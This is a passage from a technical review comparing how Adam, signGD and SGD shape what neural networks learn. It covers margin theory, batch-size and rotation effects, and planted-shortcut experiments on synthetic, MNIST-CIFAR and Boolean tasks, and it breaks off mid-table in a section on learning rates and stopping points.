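For linear models, margin theory distinguishes the two optimizers. Gradient descent favours the classifier with the largest ℓ₂ margin, and Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam without ε converges to a classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin. Nikolaos Tsilivis, Gal Vardi and Julia Kempe (2024) showed that signGD approaches solutions that meet the stationarity conditions for the largest ℓ∞ margin in a class of networks that includes the two-layer ReLU networks used here.

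The stationarity (KKT) conditions hold wherever no small change to the weights improves the margin to first order. In a linear model, only the classifiers with the largest margin meet them, but a ReLU network can meet them in several very different ways because each neuron responds to only some of the examples.

For the three cluster centres, the ℓ₂ condition allows both a straight boundary and a bent one. It requires every neuron's weight vector to be a weighted sum of the least certain examples the neuron responds to, with signs set by the labels and the outer weight. A neuron on the right-hand axis responds to both positive centres. With equal weights, their sum is a multiple of (0.45, 0), which points along the axis, so the neuron meets the condition. A neuron that points at the upper centre also meets it, because it responds only to that centre. So do neurons that point left at the negative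 centre. Combining these left-pointing neurons with neurons on the right-hand axis gives a straight boundary, while combining them with neurons that point at the upper centre gives a bent one.

The ℓ∞ condition constrains only the signs of the sum's entries. If a weight is among the largest in magnitude in the network, the corresponding entry must not have the opposite sign. For all smaller weights, the entry must be zero. A neuron along (1, 0) satisfies the condition because the vertical entry of its sum is zero. A neuron along (1, 1) responds only to the upper centre, (0.225, 0.3), and meets it because both entries of its sum are positive.

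The example illustrates Vasudeva and colleagues' point that margin theory cannot distinguish the two optimizers on separable versions of this task.

Even for linear models, Adam's solution depends on whether its denominator includes the constant ε. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) cites earlier work in which Adam with ε converges to the largest ℓ₂ margin, like gradient descent. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so ε eventually dominates the denominator and every weight's update is scaled by the same factor. Theorists often leave ε out because this effect appears very late in training and they regard it as untypical of Adam.

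### Mini-batches weaken the bend

Vasudeva and colleagues repeated their main experiment with batches of 50 out of 5,000 examples. Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's, but less bent than with full batches.

Adam's denominator offers an explanation. It averages the squares of the batch gradients, and these squares contain noise that does not cancel. If the averages are long enough to settle, Adam's step for each weight is roughly

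η · mean / √(mean² + variance / b)

where b is the batch size, and the mean and variance are those of the gradient from a single example. With the exact gradient the variance term disappears, and the step is the sign of the mean. With small batches, a weight whose gradient varies a lot around a small mean gets a much smaller step. The vertical weight is such a case, because examples from the upper and lower clusters pull it strongly in opposite directions.

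For the worked example, the formula gives these step directions for a neuron with a = +1:

| Neuron's angle | GD | Adam, exact gradient | Adam, batches of 50 | Adam, single examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 36° | 45° | 44° | 33° |
| 9.5° | 1.7° | 45° | 6° | 1.3° |

With batches of 50, a neuron at 45 degrees hardly turns, but one at 9.5 degrees turns towards the axis, as it does under gradient descent. This fits the partly flattened boundary in the experiment. With single examples, Adam turns both neurons towards the axis slightly more than gradient descent does. The calculation assumes the linear loss and very long averages, so it helps explain the mechanism but does not predict the outcome of a particular run. Adam's denominator does not distinguish two opposing clusters from random noise, so the property that keeps Adam from magnifying noise also weakens its response to the vertical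 feature.

Baek and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers on separable data. They study Adam without ε when it processes one example per step in a fixed order, and find that the data determine which margin it favours:

- If all the coordinates within each example have the same magnitude, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), Adam converges to the largest ℓ₂ margin, like gradient descent. Each example then contributes equally to the denominators of all the weights, so Adam no longer rescales them differently. Full-batch Adam on the same data converges to the largest ℓ∞ margin.
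- On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, it converged to a direction that maximizes neither margin but was closer to the ℓ₂ solution than full-batch Adam's direction was.
- On four points that each had one dominant coordinate, it still converged to the ℓ∞ solution.

The proof for the first case covers any betas with β₁ ≤ β₂. The theory for the other two assumes that β₂ is close to 1. None of these results concerns neural networks, and batches of one are an extreme case. But they show that the batch size can change which solution Adam reaches, not only how noisy its path is. Baek and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Adam's advantage over SGD in training speed shrinks with smaller batches.

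They also prove that Signum, which is signGD with momentum, stays biased toward the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size if the momentum is close enough to 1. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, so the noise largely cancels before affecting the size of the step. For the neuron at 9.5 degrees, a long enough average would recover the small upward component, and the step would again point at 45 degrees. SignGD with strong momentum may therefore model full-batch Adam well but small-batch Adam poorly.

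Batch size also changes the effect of Adam's betas. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) studies sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Its theory predicts that, for a fixed β₁, a larger β₂ pushes training towards sharper solutions when batches are large, but can counteract that push when batches are small. Experiments with language models support this reversal. Sharpness is a different property from the shape of a boundary, so we cannot infer from this result which betas produce more bend. But because batch size can reverse the effect of β₂ on sharpness, findings from full-batch runs with both betas at 0.9999 may not carry over to small batches and default settings.

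## How rotating the data can remove Adam's advantage

In the cluster task, the strong feature lies exactly along the first input axis and the weak feature along the second. SignGD relies on this alignment, which lets the second weight get a full step of its own. Rotating the data set about the origin leaves the classes just as easy to separate, but both features then affect both weights. When DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by π/32 radians (5.6 degrees), Adam and signGD learned a straight boundary instead of a bent one, and it was farther from the Bayes-optimal boundary than gradient descent's.

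### Why gradient descent follows the rotation and Adam does not

The first layer of a feedforward network multiplies the input x by a matrix W, whose rows are the neurons' incoming weights. Suppose a rotation U turns every input x into Ux. Then the weights WUᵀ, where Uᵀ is the reverse rotation, do the same job as before, because WUᵀUx = Wx. Rotating the inputs therefore amounts to rotating each neuron's incoming weights, and the later layers stay the same. The first-layer gradient G becomes GUᵀ, so a step of gradient descent gives

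WUᵀ − ηGUᵀ = (W − ηG)Uᵀ

When the data is rotated, every SGD step gives the original result, rotated in the same way, so the learned boundary rotates with the data and is otherwise unchanged. This property is called rotation equivariance. Strictly, it requires rotating the starting weights too, but Gaussian starting weights favour no direction, so leaving them unrotated makes no difference on average.

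Adam lacks this property because it squares and rescales each gradient entry separately. Squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first, unless the rotation only reorders the axes or flips their signs, as a quarter turn does.

A single neuron shows the effect. DePavia and colleagues use ω ≈ 4.83, μ = 1.15 and σ = 1, which puts the positive centres at (2.66, ±1.15) and the negative centre at (−2.90, 0). Take a neuron with outer weight +1 that points 45 degrees below the horizontal axis, and rotate it together with the data by 5.6 degrees (the descent directions again leave out the factor of ¼):

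| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's angle | −45° | −39.4° |
| Descent direction | (5.14, −0.26) | (5.14, 0.25) |
| Angle of GD's step | −2.9° | 2.7° |
| SignGD's step | η(1, −1), at −45° | η(1, 1), at 45° |

Rotating the data by 5.6 degrees turns GD's step by the same angle, but turns SignGD's step by 90 degrees. This is because the rotation mixes a little of the gradient's large horizontal component into its small vertical component, reversing the vertical component's sign. Under SignGD, the neuron now moves towards the upper diagonal, along with the neurons that started above the axis.

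### The theorem and the order of its quantifiers

DePavia and colleagues prove that for any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees, there is a version of the cluster task on which signGD learns a bent boundary before the rotation and the straight line x₁ = −x₂ after it. They do this by showing that, for suitable clusters, the signs of a neuron's gradient are the same whichever way the neuron points.

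As before, all three clusters pull a neuron with outer weight +1 in the same direction along the data's own horizontal axis, and at least one always activates the neuron substantially. For ω above about 2.41, the pull is at least (μ/2)(cω − 2/ω), where c = Φ(μ/σ) is at least ½. Rotating the data by an angle γ of up to 45 degrees makes a fraction sin γ of this pull act on the second weight.

Two other forces can oppose it there. The pulls towards the two positive clusters may fail to cancel, which contributes at most μ cos γ, and the correction term from the gradient formula contributes at most about 0.8σ. The second entry of the descent direction is therefore positive for every neuron with outer weight +1 if

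(μ/2)(cω − 2/ω) sin γ > μ cos γ + 0.8σ

The first entry is then positive too, because it receives the larger fraction cos γ of the main pull. Every signGD step moves such a neuron by η(1, 1) and a neuron with outer weight −1 by −η(1, 1). These steps eventually outweigh the starting weights, so all the neurons end up on one diagonal. The classifier is then linear, as it is when they all lie on the horizontal axis, and its boundary is the line x₁ = −x₂, perpendicular to the neurons. This boundary does not depend on γ, and it coincides with GD's boundary only when the rotation is exactly 45 degrees.

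The theorem applies to data chosen after the rotation is fixed. A large enough ω makes the horizontal pull dominate even when sin γ is tiny. On a given data set, however, a small rotation may not straighten signGD's boundary. With the exact gradient and the clusters in the table above, signGD can keep neurons on the lower diagonal until the rotation reaches about 3.7 degrees. In the worked example from the earlier sections (μ = 0.3, ω = 2, σ = 0.1), the limit is about 33 degrees because the vertical pull is much stronger.

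The order also limits what the theorem implies about accuracy. At π/32, the inequality requires ω above 20, so the arms of the Bayes-optimal boundary lean less than 3 degrees from the data's own vertical axis, and every cluster centre is at least 16 standard deviations from the origin. GD's and signGD's lines then both classify virtually every example correctly, even though they are 39 degrees apart. DePavia and colleagues conclude that arbitrarily small perturbations can significantly worsen generalization, but for small angles the theorem shows only that the boundary's position gets worse, not that the error rate does.

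### Tests with Adam and finite data

The experiments give better evidence of a loss in accuracy. DePavia and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs with full batches, the linear loss and a learning rate of 0.01, and they set both of Adam's betas to 0.9999 and its ε to 10⁻⁸. Adam and signGD both learned the predicted line x₁ = −x₂ at π/32 and at π/4. At π/32, they did so even in a network with bias terms and all layers trainable.

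Neither angle meets the theorem's condition for these clusters. DePavia and colleagues acknowledge this for π/32 but say that π/4 qualifies. In fact, π/4 narrowly fails by their formula, since σ/μ is 0.87 and the limit is 0.80. The failure is harmless because the proof uses loose bounds, and the exact gradient at π/4 has the required signs in every direction.

At π/32 the signs are not constant, but the neurons still end up on the diagonal. A neuron with outer weight +1 that points between about 52 and 78 degrees below the horizontal still takes a downward step, η(1, −1). This turns it towards −45 degrees, but before it gets there, the vertical component of the step changes sign and the neuron starts to move upwards.

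We can calculate the error rates from the boundaries that the theory predicts for this task:

| Boundary | Examples misclassified |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.26% |
| GD, at any rotation | 0.29% |
| SignGD, unrotated (bent) | 0.33% |
| SignGD, rotated by π/32 | 3.0% |
| SignGD, rotated by π/4 | 0.29% |

The rotation by π/32 raises signGD's error about ninefold. Most of the new errors fall on one of the two positive clusters, which is much closer to the diagonal than to GD's line. Even before the rotation, the bent boundary was no more accurate than the straight one. Its arms lean further than is optimal, which adds slightly more error than the bend removes. On this version of the task, the rotation therefore removes a richer boundary but not an advantage in accuracy.

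These results show that whether Adam learns a rich, nonlinear boundary depends on the coordinates that describe the data, not only on the algorithm. Theorem 2 of Vasudeva and colleagues still holds for aligned data, and gradient descent still learns a straight boundary at every angle. The earlier caveat about full batches and long averages also applies to these experiments.

### Choosing better coordinates

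If the wrong coordinates cause the problem, one remedy is to find suitable coordinates before training. DePavia and colleagues use a method with four steps:

1. Draw many random settings of the network's weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at each setting and average the matrices ggᵀ. This average estimates the expected gradient outer product (EGOP), which has one row and one column per weight.
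3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions in weight space, and those with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss changes most.
4. Write the weights as θ = Vz, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors, and train z with Adam.

Rotating the data also rotates the gradients and the eigenvectors, so the loss as a function of z does not change. Adam therefore receives the same gradients and returns the same z, which V turns into a rotated version of the original boundary. DePavia and colleagues prove this for feedforward networks of any depth and for any deterministic optimizer that uses only gradients. They assume that ties between eigenvalues are resolved consistently, which they consider a mild condition for real data. In the idealized cluster task, however, most of the eigenvalues are equal because every neuron is subject to the same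 forces.

The proof shows only that the boundary has the same shape at every rotation. The evidence that this shape is bent comes from experiments, which required setting ε to 3.0 instead of 10⁻⁸. In the original coordinates, an ε this large makes Adam's boundary nearly straight even on unrotated data, so the bend depends on combining the larger ε with the change of coordinates.

The structure of the task suggests why the combination works. Under the linear loss, all the neurons share a pull along the data's horizontal axis, and the leading eigenvector collects this pull into a single coordinate with a very large gradient. Adam shrinks the step in that coordinate. In the other coordinates, ε dominates the denominator, so Adam behaves much like gradient descent. The horizontal pull therefore weakens relative to the vertical pulls, and the neurons can stay off the axis. DePavia and colleagues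 did not test this explanation.

Their group originally developed the method to speed up training. In *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization*, DePavia, Cruzado and colleagues (2025) analyse Adagrad, a forerunner of Adam that sums squared gradients instead of averaging them. They prove that the method improves the bound on Adagrad's convergence near a minimum, with exact gradients, when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. In the best case, the bound improves by a factor equal to the number of weights. The gain disappears if the leading eigenvector already lies along a coordinate axis. These results do not address which features the network learns.

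The full matrix is too large for most networks, since a million weights would require a trillion entries. Shampoo, an older optimizer, uses two smaller matrices per layer. If G is the layer's gradient matrix, Shampoo sums GGᵀ over the steps to get L and GᵀG to get R, and then moves the weights along

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Rotating the data changes the first layer's G to GUᵀ. This leaves L unchanged and turns R into URUᵀ, so the step becomes the old step times Uᵀ, as in gradient descent. SOAP, a more recent optimizer, runs Adam in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of similar matrices. DePavia and colleagues prove equivariance for Shampoo and explain that the argument extends to SOAP. They also show that the first layer's input-side matrix R is enough for equivariance. In practice, implementations update the matrix roots only periodically, and the proof then requires computing them on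 the first step. As with the EGOP method, equivariance does not imply that either optimizer learns a bent boundary.

### Do real networks have special axes?

A general rotation mixes the input coordinates, so each pixel value in an image becomes a weighted sum of many pixel values. Preprocessing can do this, for example by replacing pixels with principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). Turning a square image by 90 degrees, however, only reorders its pixels, so it doesn't put Adam at a disadvantage.

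Each pixel axis represents the brightness at one position, but a bird or a background covers many pixels, so we can't assume that a core or spurious feature lies along a single axis, as it does in the cluster task. For text, the natural axes are the words or word pieces, each of which has its own row in the embedding table. The coordinates within an embedding have no clear meaning before training.

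In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) tested how much Adam's training speed depends on the standard axes. At each step they rotated the gradient, calculated Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated that update back. Random rotations across all the weights slowed training by 16% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and by 96% for a vision transformer with 22 million. The rotations barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network for images.

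Rotating only within each neuron's incoming weights did not slow any of the three networks, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Rotating the inputs causes the same type of change in a first layer, so the experiment is some evidence that Adam's speed does not depend on special input axes. But it did not measure which features the networks learned.

Some rotations make training faster than it is on the standard axes. When Zhang and colleagues rotated each layer's gradient using its singular vectors, recalculated every 250 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation. The optimizer in *ARO* (2026) also speeds up language-model training by adapting the rotation to the gradients during training.

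In a hidden layer with ReLUs, the neurons define natural axes because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, should have no such axes. Yet in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that its coordinates are special in trained models. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam's separate rescaling of each dimension. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, also identifies Adam as the cause. The optimizer can therefore create special axes in a hidden layer, whereas the axes of the cluster task come from the data.

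Attention heads offer a cleaner test, because a head compares words using only the product of two weight matrices, and rotating both matrices together leaves that product unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair differed only by such a rotation, so they started out computing the same function. They stayed equivalent up to rounding error when trained with SGD, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. An Adam variant that uses one shared scale for all the weights also kept the pairs equivalent.

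Singh also found that Adam spreads what it learns over more directions than SGD even when the axes are arbitrary, so this effect doesn't depend on features lying along the axes. The effective rank, which measures how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix, averaged 17.1 for Adam's changes to the attention products, 14.2 for the shared-scale variant's and 12.3 for SGD's.

More directions did not mean a better solution in a second experiment, in which Singh reconstructed a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. Singh compared Adam with the shared-scale variant and with an intermediate version that shares one scale within each row. The intermediate version is unaffected by rotations of the internal coordinates but still rescales some weights more than others:

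| Optimizer | Effective rank | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 14.5 | 0.570 |
| One scale per row | 9.0 | 0.461 |
| One shared scale | 5.4 | 0.201 |

Removing the dependence on the axes eliminated about 60% of Adam's extra rank but only 30% of its extra error. Singh attributes the rest to the remaining differences in step size, which let weak directions grow early. The true matrix had only three directions, so most of the directions that Adam added were wrong.

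## Experiments with a planted shortcut

In natural data, it is hard to know which features a network could have used. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut, an easy cue that they add to the data. They can later change or remove the cue and see how this affects the network's predictions.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Shah and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. Their synthetic data combine two types of coordinate. In a linear coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a five-slab coordinate, the classes alternate over five separate intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. The main data set has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and any one of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly.

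Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network relied on by scrambling some of them, replacing their values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. They then measured the AUC, which is 1 if the network's scores rank every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 if the ranking is random. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced the AUC of networks trained with SGD to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00. The networks could learn the slabs, since the same training reached 100% accuracy once the linear coordinate was removed.

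AUC is a stricter test than accuracy here. If a network used the slabs only to adjust its confidence, its accuracy would still be about 50% after the linear coordinate was scrambled, but its AUC would be above 0.5. Scrambling tests only the output, so it cannot detect any feature that the hidden layers contain but the last layer ignores.

The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars, and the other pairs 1 with trucks. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so they are nearly as informative as the digits. Yet four standard image networks trained with SGD on the stacked images did not use the photographs. Scrambling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53.

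The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another synthetic data set, noise limited the linear coordinate to 95% accuracy, while each slab coordinate allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of SGD settings for each network size, and the best networks reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on test data.

They also proved a version of the result for a two-layer network. The data resemble the three clusters from earlier sections, with negative examples at (−1, 0) and positive ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1), plus many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the first coordinate are larger than those on the second by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. This happens because the two positive clusters cancel each other on the second coordinate, as before.

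### Adam ignored it too

Shah and colleagues also tried Adam and RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that rescales each gradient entry but does not average the gradients. They trained networks with two hidden layers and one of four activation functions on two synthetic data sets. One data set had a linear coordinate and many seven-slab coordinates, and the other had a five-slab coordinate in place of the linear one. In all 24 combinations of optimizer, activation function and data set, scrambling the simplest coordinate reduced the AUC to between 0.495 and 0.502, so networks trained with Adam ignored the harder features as completely as those trained with SGD.

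This result counts against any general claim that Adam learns several features where SGD learns one. At least three differences from the cluster task could explain it:

- **Rotation.** By default, Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to their synthetic data, so no feature lay along an input axis. As the previous section explained, a rotation can remove Adam's tendency to learn a bent boundary.
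- **No remaining errors.** The simplest coordinate classifies every training example correctly, which under cross-entropy leaves little to drive further learning. The theorems about clusters avoid this by using a linear loss.
- **Harder features.** In the cluster task, distance from the horizontal axis is a useful clue to the label. Shah and colleagues chose their five-slab and seven-slab coordinates so that both classes have the same variance, which makes distance from the centre a much weaker clue.

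Repeating the Adam runs without the rotation would test the first explanation, but Shah and colleagues report no such comparison.

### A coloured patch on handwritten digits

Vasudeva and colleagues planted their simplest shortcut in MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They put a 2 by 2 pixel patch in the top left corner, red on images of the digit 0 and green on images of 1 and 2. The network had to tell the zeros from the other two digits. It had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, small initial weights and fixed outer weights, as in the theory. For the test, they swapped the colours.

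| | Accuracy after the colour swap | Agreement with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

Every test image has the wrong colour, so a network that relied only on the patch would score 0%, not 50%. The network trained with SGD therefore relied substantially on the digits, unlike the networks of Shah and colleagues, which ignored the harder feature. The network trained with Adam relied on the digits more and made fewer than half as many errors.

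The agreement column gives the share of test images on which the network and a separately trained linear model predict the same class. Vasudeva and colleagues use it to measure how complex the boundary is, and conclude that Adam's is more nonlinear. But the Adam network's low agreement follows almost entirely from its higher accuracy, so the figures contain less independent evidence than they seem to. With two classes, exactly one of two classifiers is right whenever they disagree, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of images on which they disagree. The linear model's accuracy must therefore be within 4.5 points of the SGD network's and within 16 points of the Adam network's, which puts it at about 70%. A network with 86% accuracy can agree with a 70% model on at most 84% of the images, which is the Adam network's figure.

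Agreement was also measured against only one linear model, which was trained on images with the patch and presumably gave the patch a lot of weight. A linear model that gave less weight to the patch and more to the digit's pixels might agree with Adam's network much more often. So the experiment is good evidence that Adam's network relied less on the patch, but weak evidence that its boundary was more nonlinear.

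Adam's advantage here may not require a bent boundary at all. The patch occupies a few inputs with large gradients, while a digit is spread over many inputs with smaller ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the patch has 8 inputs with a gradient of 1 and the digit has 200 inputs with a gradient of 0.2. A weight's first step changes the output in proportion to the step times the strength of the input's signal, which is roughly proportional to the gradient. Adding up over all the inputs gives:

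- gradient descent: 8 × 1² = 8 for the patch and 200 × 0.2² = 8 for the digit
- signGD: 8 × 1 = 8 for the patch and 200 × 0.2 = 40 for the digit

The digit and the patch start with equal influence under gradient descent, but the digit has five times the patch's influence under signGD, whose first step is the same as Adam's. If this explanation is right, Adam should do worse when the shortcut is spread thinly over many inputs and the core feature is concentrated in a few. Vasudeva and colleagues did not vary the patch in this way. The strength of the shortcut may also matter. In a similar experiment with digits and a planted pixel, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that SGD can beat Adam.

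### Digits stacked on photographs

In their second experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues used MNIST-CIFAR again but made the digit a less reliable guide to the label. The photograph, a car or a truck, always determines the label, while the digit matches it in only 95% or 99% of training images. A network that relies only on the digit gets the mismatched images wrong, so to fit them it has to learn the photographs or memorise the exceptions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cars and trucks, which would give about 500 exceptions at 95% and 100 at 99%.

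Vasudeva and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, from random starting weights. They sorted the test images into four groups of equal size, by digit and vehicle, and report three versions of worst-group accuracy:

- **Original accuracy** uses the stacked images as they are.
- **Core-only accuracy** replaces the digit with a black area.
- **Decoded accuracy** uses the stacked images again, after the researchers have retrained only the last layer, with logistic regression on data in which digit and label are unrelated. It measures what the hidden layers contain, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

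The table gives the averages over five random seeds, in percent, with the variation between seeds:

| Network and correlation | Optimizer | Original | Core-only | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 1.8 | 71.0 ± 0.6 |
| | Adam | 14.2 ± 3.2 | 20.6 ± 5.8 | 84.7 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 60.4 ± 7.1 |
| | Adam | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.7 |
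| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 59.3 ± 3.9 |
| | Adam | 9.6 ± 4.2 | 18.3 ± 5.3 | 82.7 ± 1.0 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 47.6 ± 8.6 |
| | Adam | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 3.3 ± 3.0 | 69.1 ± 3.3 |

At 95% correlation, Adam leads on all three measures. But its ResNet-18 still has an original accuracy of only 14.2%, meaning it followed the digit on about 86% of the images in the worst group. If deployed as they were, both the Adam and SGD networks would classify digits rather than vehicles.

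At 99% correlation, networks trained with either optimizer fail the original test almost completely, and SGD scores slightly higher on ResNet-34. But the decoded accuracy of Adam's networks is 11 points higher for ResNet-18 and more than 21 points higher for ResNet-34. SGD's ResNet-34 has a decoded accuracy of 47.6%, which is no better than guessing, so its hidden layers contain little usable information about the vehicle. The hidden layers of Adam's ResNet-34 contain a good deal, but its last layer barely uses it. Adam's advantage at this correlation therefore helps only if someone knows about the shortcut and has balanced data for retraining the last layer.

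In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) help explain why retraining a single layer can have such a large effect. They retrained the last layer of a network for stacked images of this kind twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. The first version gave substantial weight to 86 neurons and the second to 81, but only 5 neurons were in both sets. The two features were largely in separate neurons, so a new last layer could rely on one set and nearly ignore the other.

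Both additional measures have weaknesses. Core-only accuracy is measured on images unlike any in the training set, where every image had a digit. If the black area makes the network predict the same class every time, its worst-group accuracy is 0%, however much it has learned about vehicles. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, but Adam's higher scores at 95% show that its networks used the photographs to some extent.

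Decoded accuracy can overstate what training achieved. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work that partly decoded features from untrained networks, so a score above 50% does not prove that training created the feature. Vasudeva and colleagues do not report decoded accuracy for an untrained network. This makes the absolute scores harder to interpret than the gap between the optimizers, because training started from random weights with both. The measure can also miss a feature if the hidden layers encode it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

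### A planted bit in a Boolean function

The third experiment uses a task that Qiu and colleagues designed to control exactly how complex each feature is. Every input is a list of values that are +1 or −1. The core feature is a "staircase" function of some of these values:

f(x) = +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

Each term is a product with one more factor than the term before, and the function returns +1 if at least half of the products are +1. The name refers to how networks learn the function. The first term depends on a single input, and learning it makes the next term easier to find.

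Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 10,000 examples with 50 inputs each. Eight core inputs determined the label through a staircase function, one planted bit matched the label in 90% of examples, and the other 41 inputs were irrelevant. The planted bit was a far stronger clue than any single core input; x₁ alone matched the label only about 64% of the time.

Here they measured decoded correlation instead of decoded accuracy. As before, they retrained the last layer, once to predict the core function and once to predict the planted bit. A correlation of 1 means the retrained network is always right, and 0 usually means it is guessing. With eight core inputs, however, ties among the products count as +1, so the label is +1 in about 64% of cases, and a network that always answered +1 would have a core correlation of 0.27.

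In the main run, the decoded core correlation was 0.51 for SGD's network and 0.87 for Adam's. The decoded correlation with the planted bit was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam. SGD's accuracy is about what the planted bit alone would give on data with the same mix as the training set.

The main run uses the starting weights with which SGD did worst. Vasudeva and colleagues also report three other ways of setting them, and a harder task with nine core inputs:

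| Task and starting weights | Core, SGD | Core, Adam | Planted bit, SGD | Planted bit, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 core inputs, normal (main run) | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 8 core inputs, normal, 10 times smaller | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 8 core inputs, normal, 100 times smaller | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 8 core inputs, uniform | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 9 core inputs, uniform | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

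Adam's core correlation exceeds SGD's by 0.36 in the main run but by only 0.08 to 0.14 with the other starting weights, because SGD's result depends heavily on them while Adam's hardly changes. In the task with nine core inputs, the gap is 0.47. The label is balanced in that task, so a constant answer would have a core correlation of 0, and SGD's 0.23 means that its hidden layers contained little of the core function.

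The training curves show that both networks learned the planted bit early. SGD's network then slowly learned part of the core function and kept the bit, while Adam's learned most of the core function and soon lost much of the bit. By the end of training in the main run, the decoded correlations with Adam were 0.95 for the core function and 0.20 for the bit, compared with 0.51 and 0.81 with SGD.

A result by Qiu and colleagues suggests why SGD is slow to learn the core function. Let λ be the share of examples in which the bit matches the label. Once the network has learned to use the bit as well as possible, it is already fairly confident about most examples, and the average gradient for the core function shrinks by a factor of

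4λ(1 − λ)

This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. SGD's steps towards the core function shrink by the same factor. Adam's shrink less because its denominator shrinks too. Without batch noise, the smaller denominator fully offsets the smaller gradient, so Adam's steps keep their normal size. If noise dominates the denominator, the same assumptions imply that Adam's steps shrink only by the square root of the factor, to 0.6 of their normal size at λ = 0.9 and 0.2 at λ = 0.99. This argument applies to weights that serve only the core function. Such weights are plausible here because the bit and the core function use different inputs. Neither team tested this explanation, but it fits the gap in core correlation.

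It does not explain why Adam's network drops the bit. In the model that Qiu and colleagues use, the output is the sum of a core part with strength γ_c and a spurious part with strength γ_s, and the loss is

−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They state that the best γ_s tends to zero as the network becomes certain of the core function. The formula gives a different limit. Setting the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero yields log(λ/(1 − λ)) when γ_c = 0 and half that value when γ_c is large. At λ = 0.9, the best γ_s therefore falls from 2.2 to 1.1 and stays there. The bit becomes unimportant compared with a growing γ_c, but the loss never favours removing it.

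Adam does not always drop the shortcut either. Qiu and colleagues list Adam as their default optimizer for stacked images, and after retraining the last layer they could still recover the spurious feature with a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the core feature. In their Boolean experiments, which used SGD, the network kept the spurious feature when λ was high but gradually lost it when λ was about 0.6.

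These numbers are also in tension with the idea of rich features. Vasudeva and colleagues count a low correlation with the bit as a success, which it is if the goal is to avoid a shortcut. But if "rich" means covering several predictive directions, a network that swaps one feature for another has become more accurate without becoming richer in that sense. If the bit had been a legitimate clue, losing it would have been a disadvantage.

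### Learning rates and stopping points

A comparison of optimizers can go wrong if one of them has a badly chosen learning rate, or if the researchers stop the runs at different stages. The second problem is especially serious here because networks tend to learn simple features first. If SGD is merely slower, its network will look simpler at any given time, even if it would end up with the same features. Vasudeva and colleagues handled these problems differently in each experiment:

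| Experiment | Learning rates | When they compared the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Fixed: 0.1 for SGD, 0.001 for Adam | At the same training loss, 0.005 |
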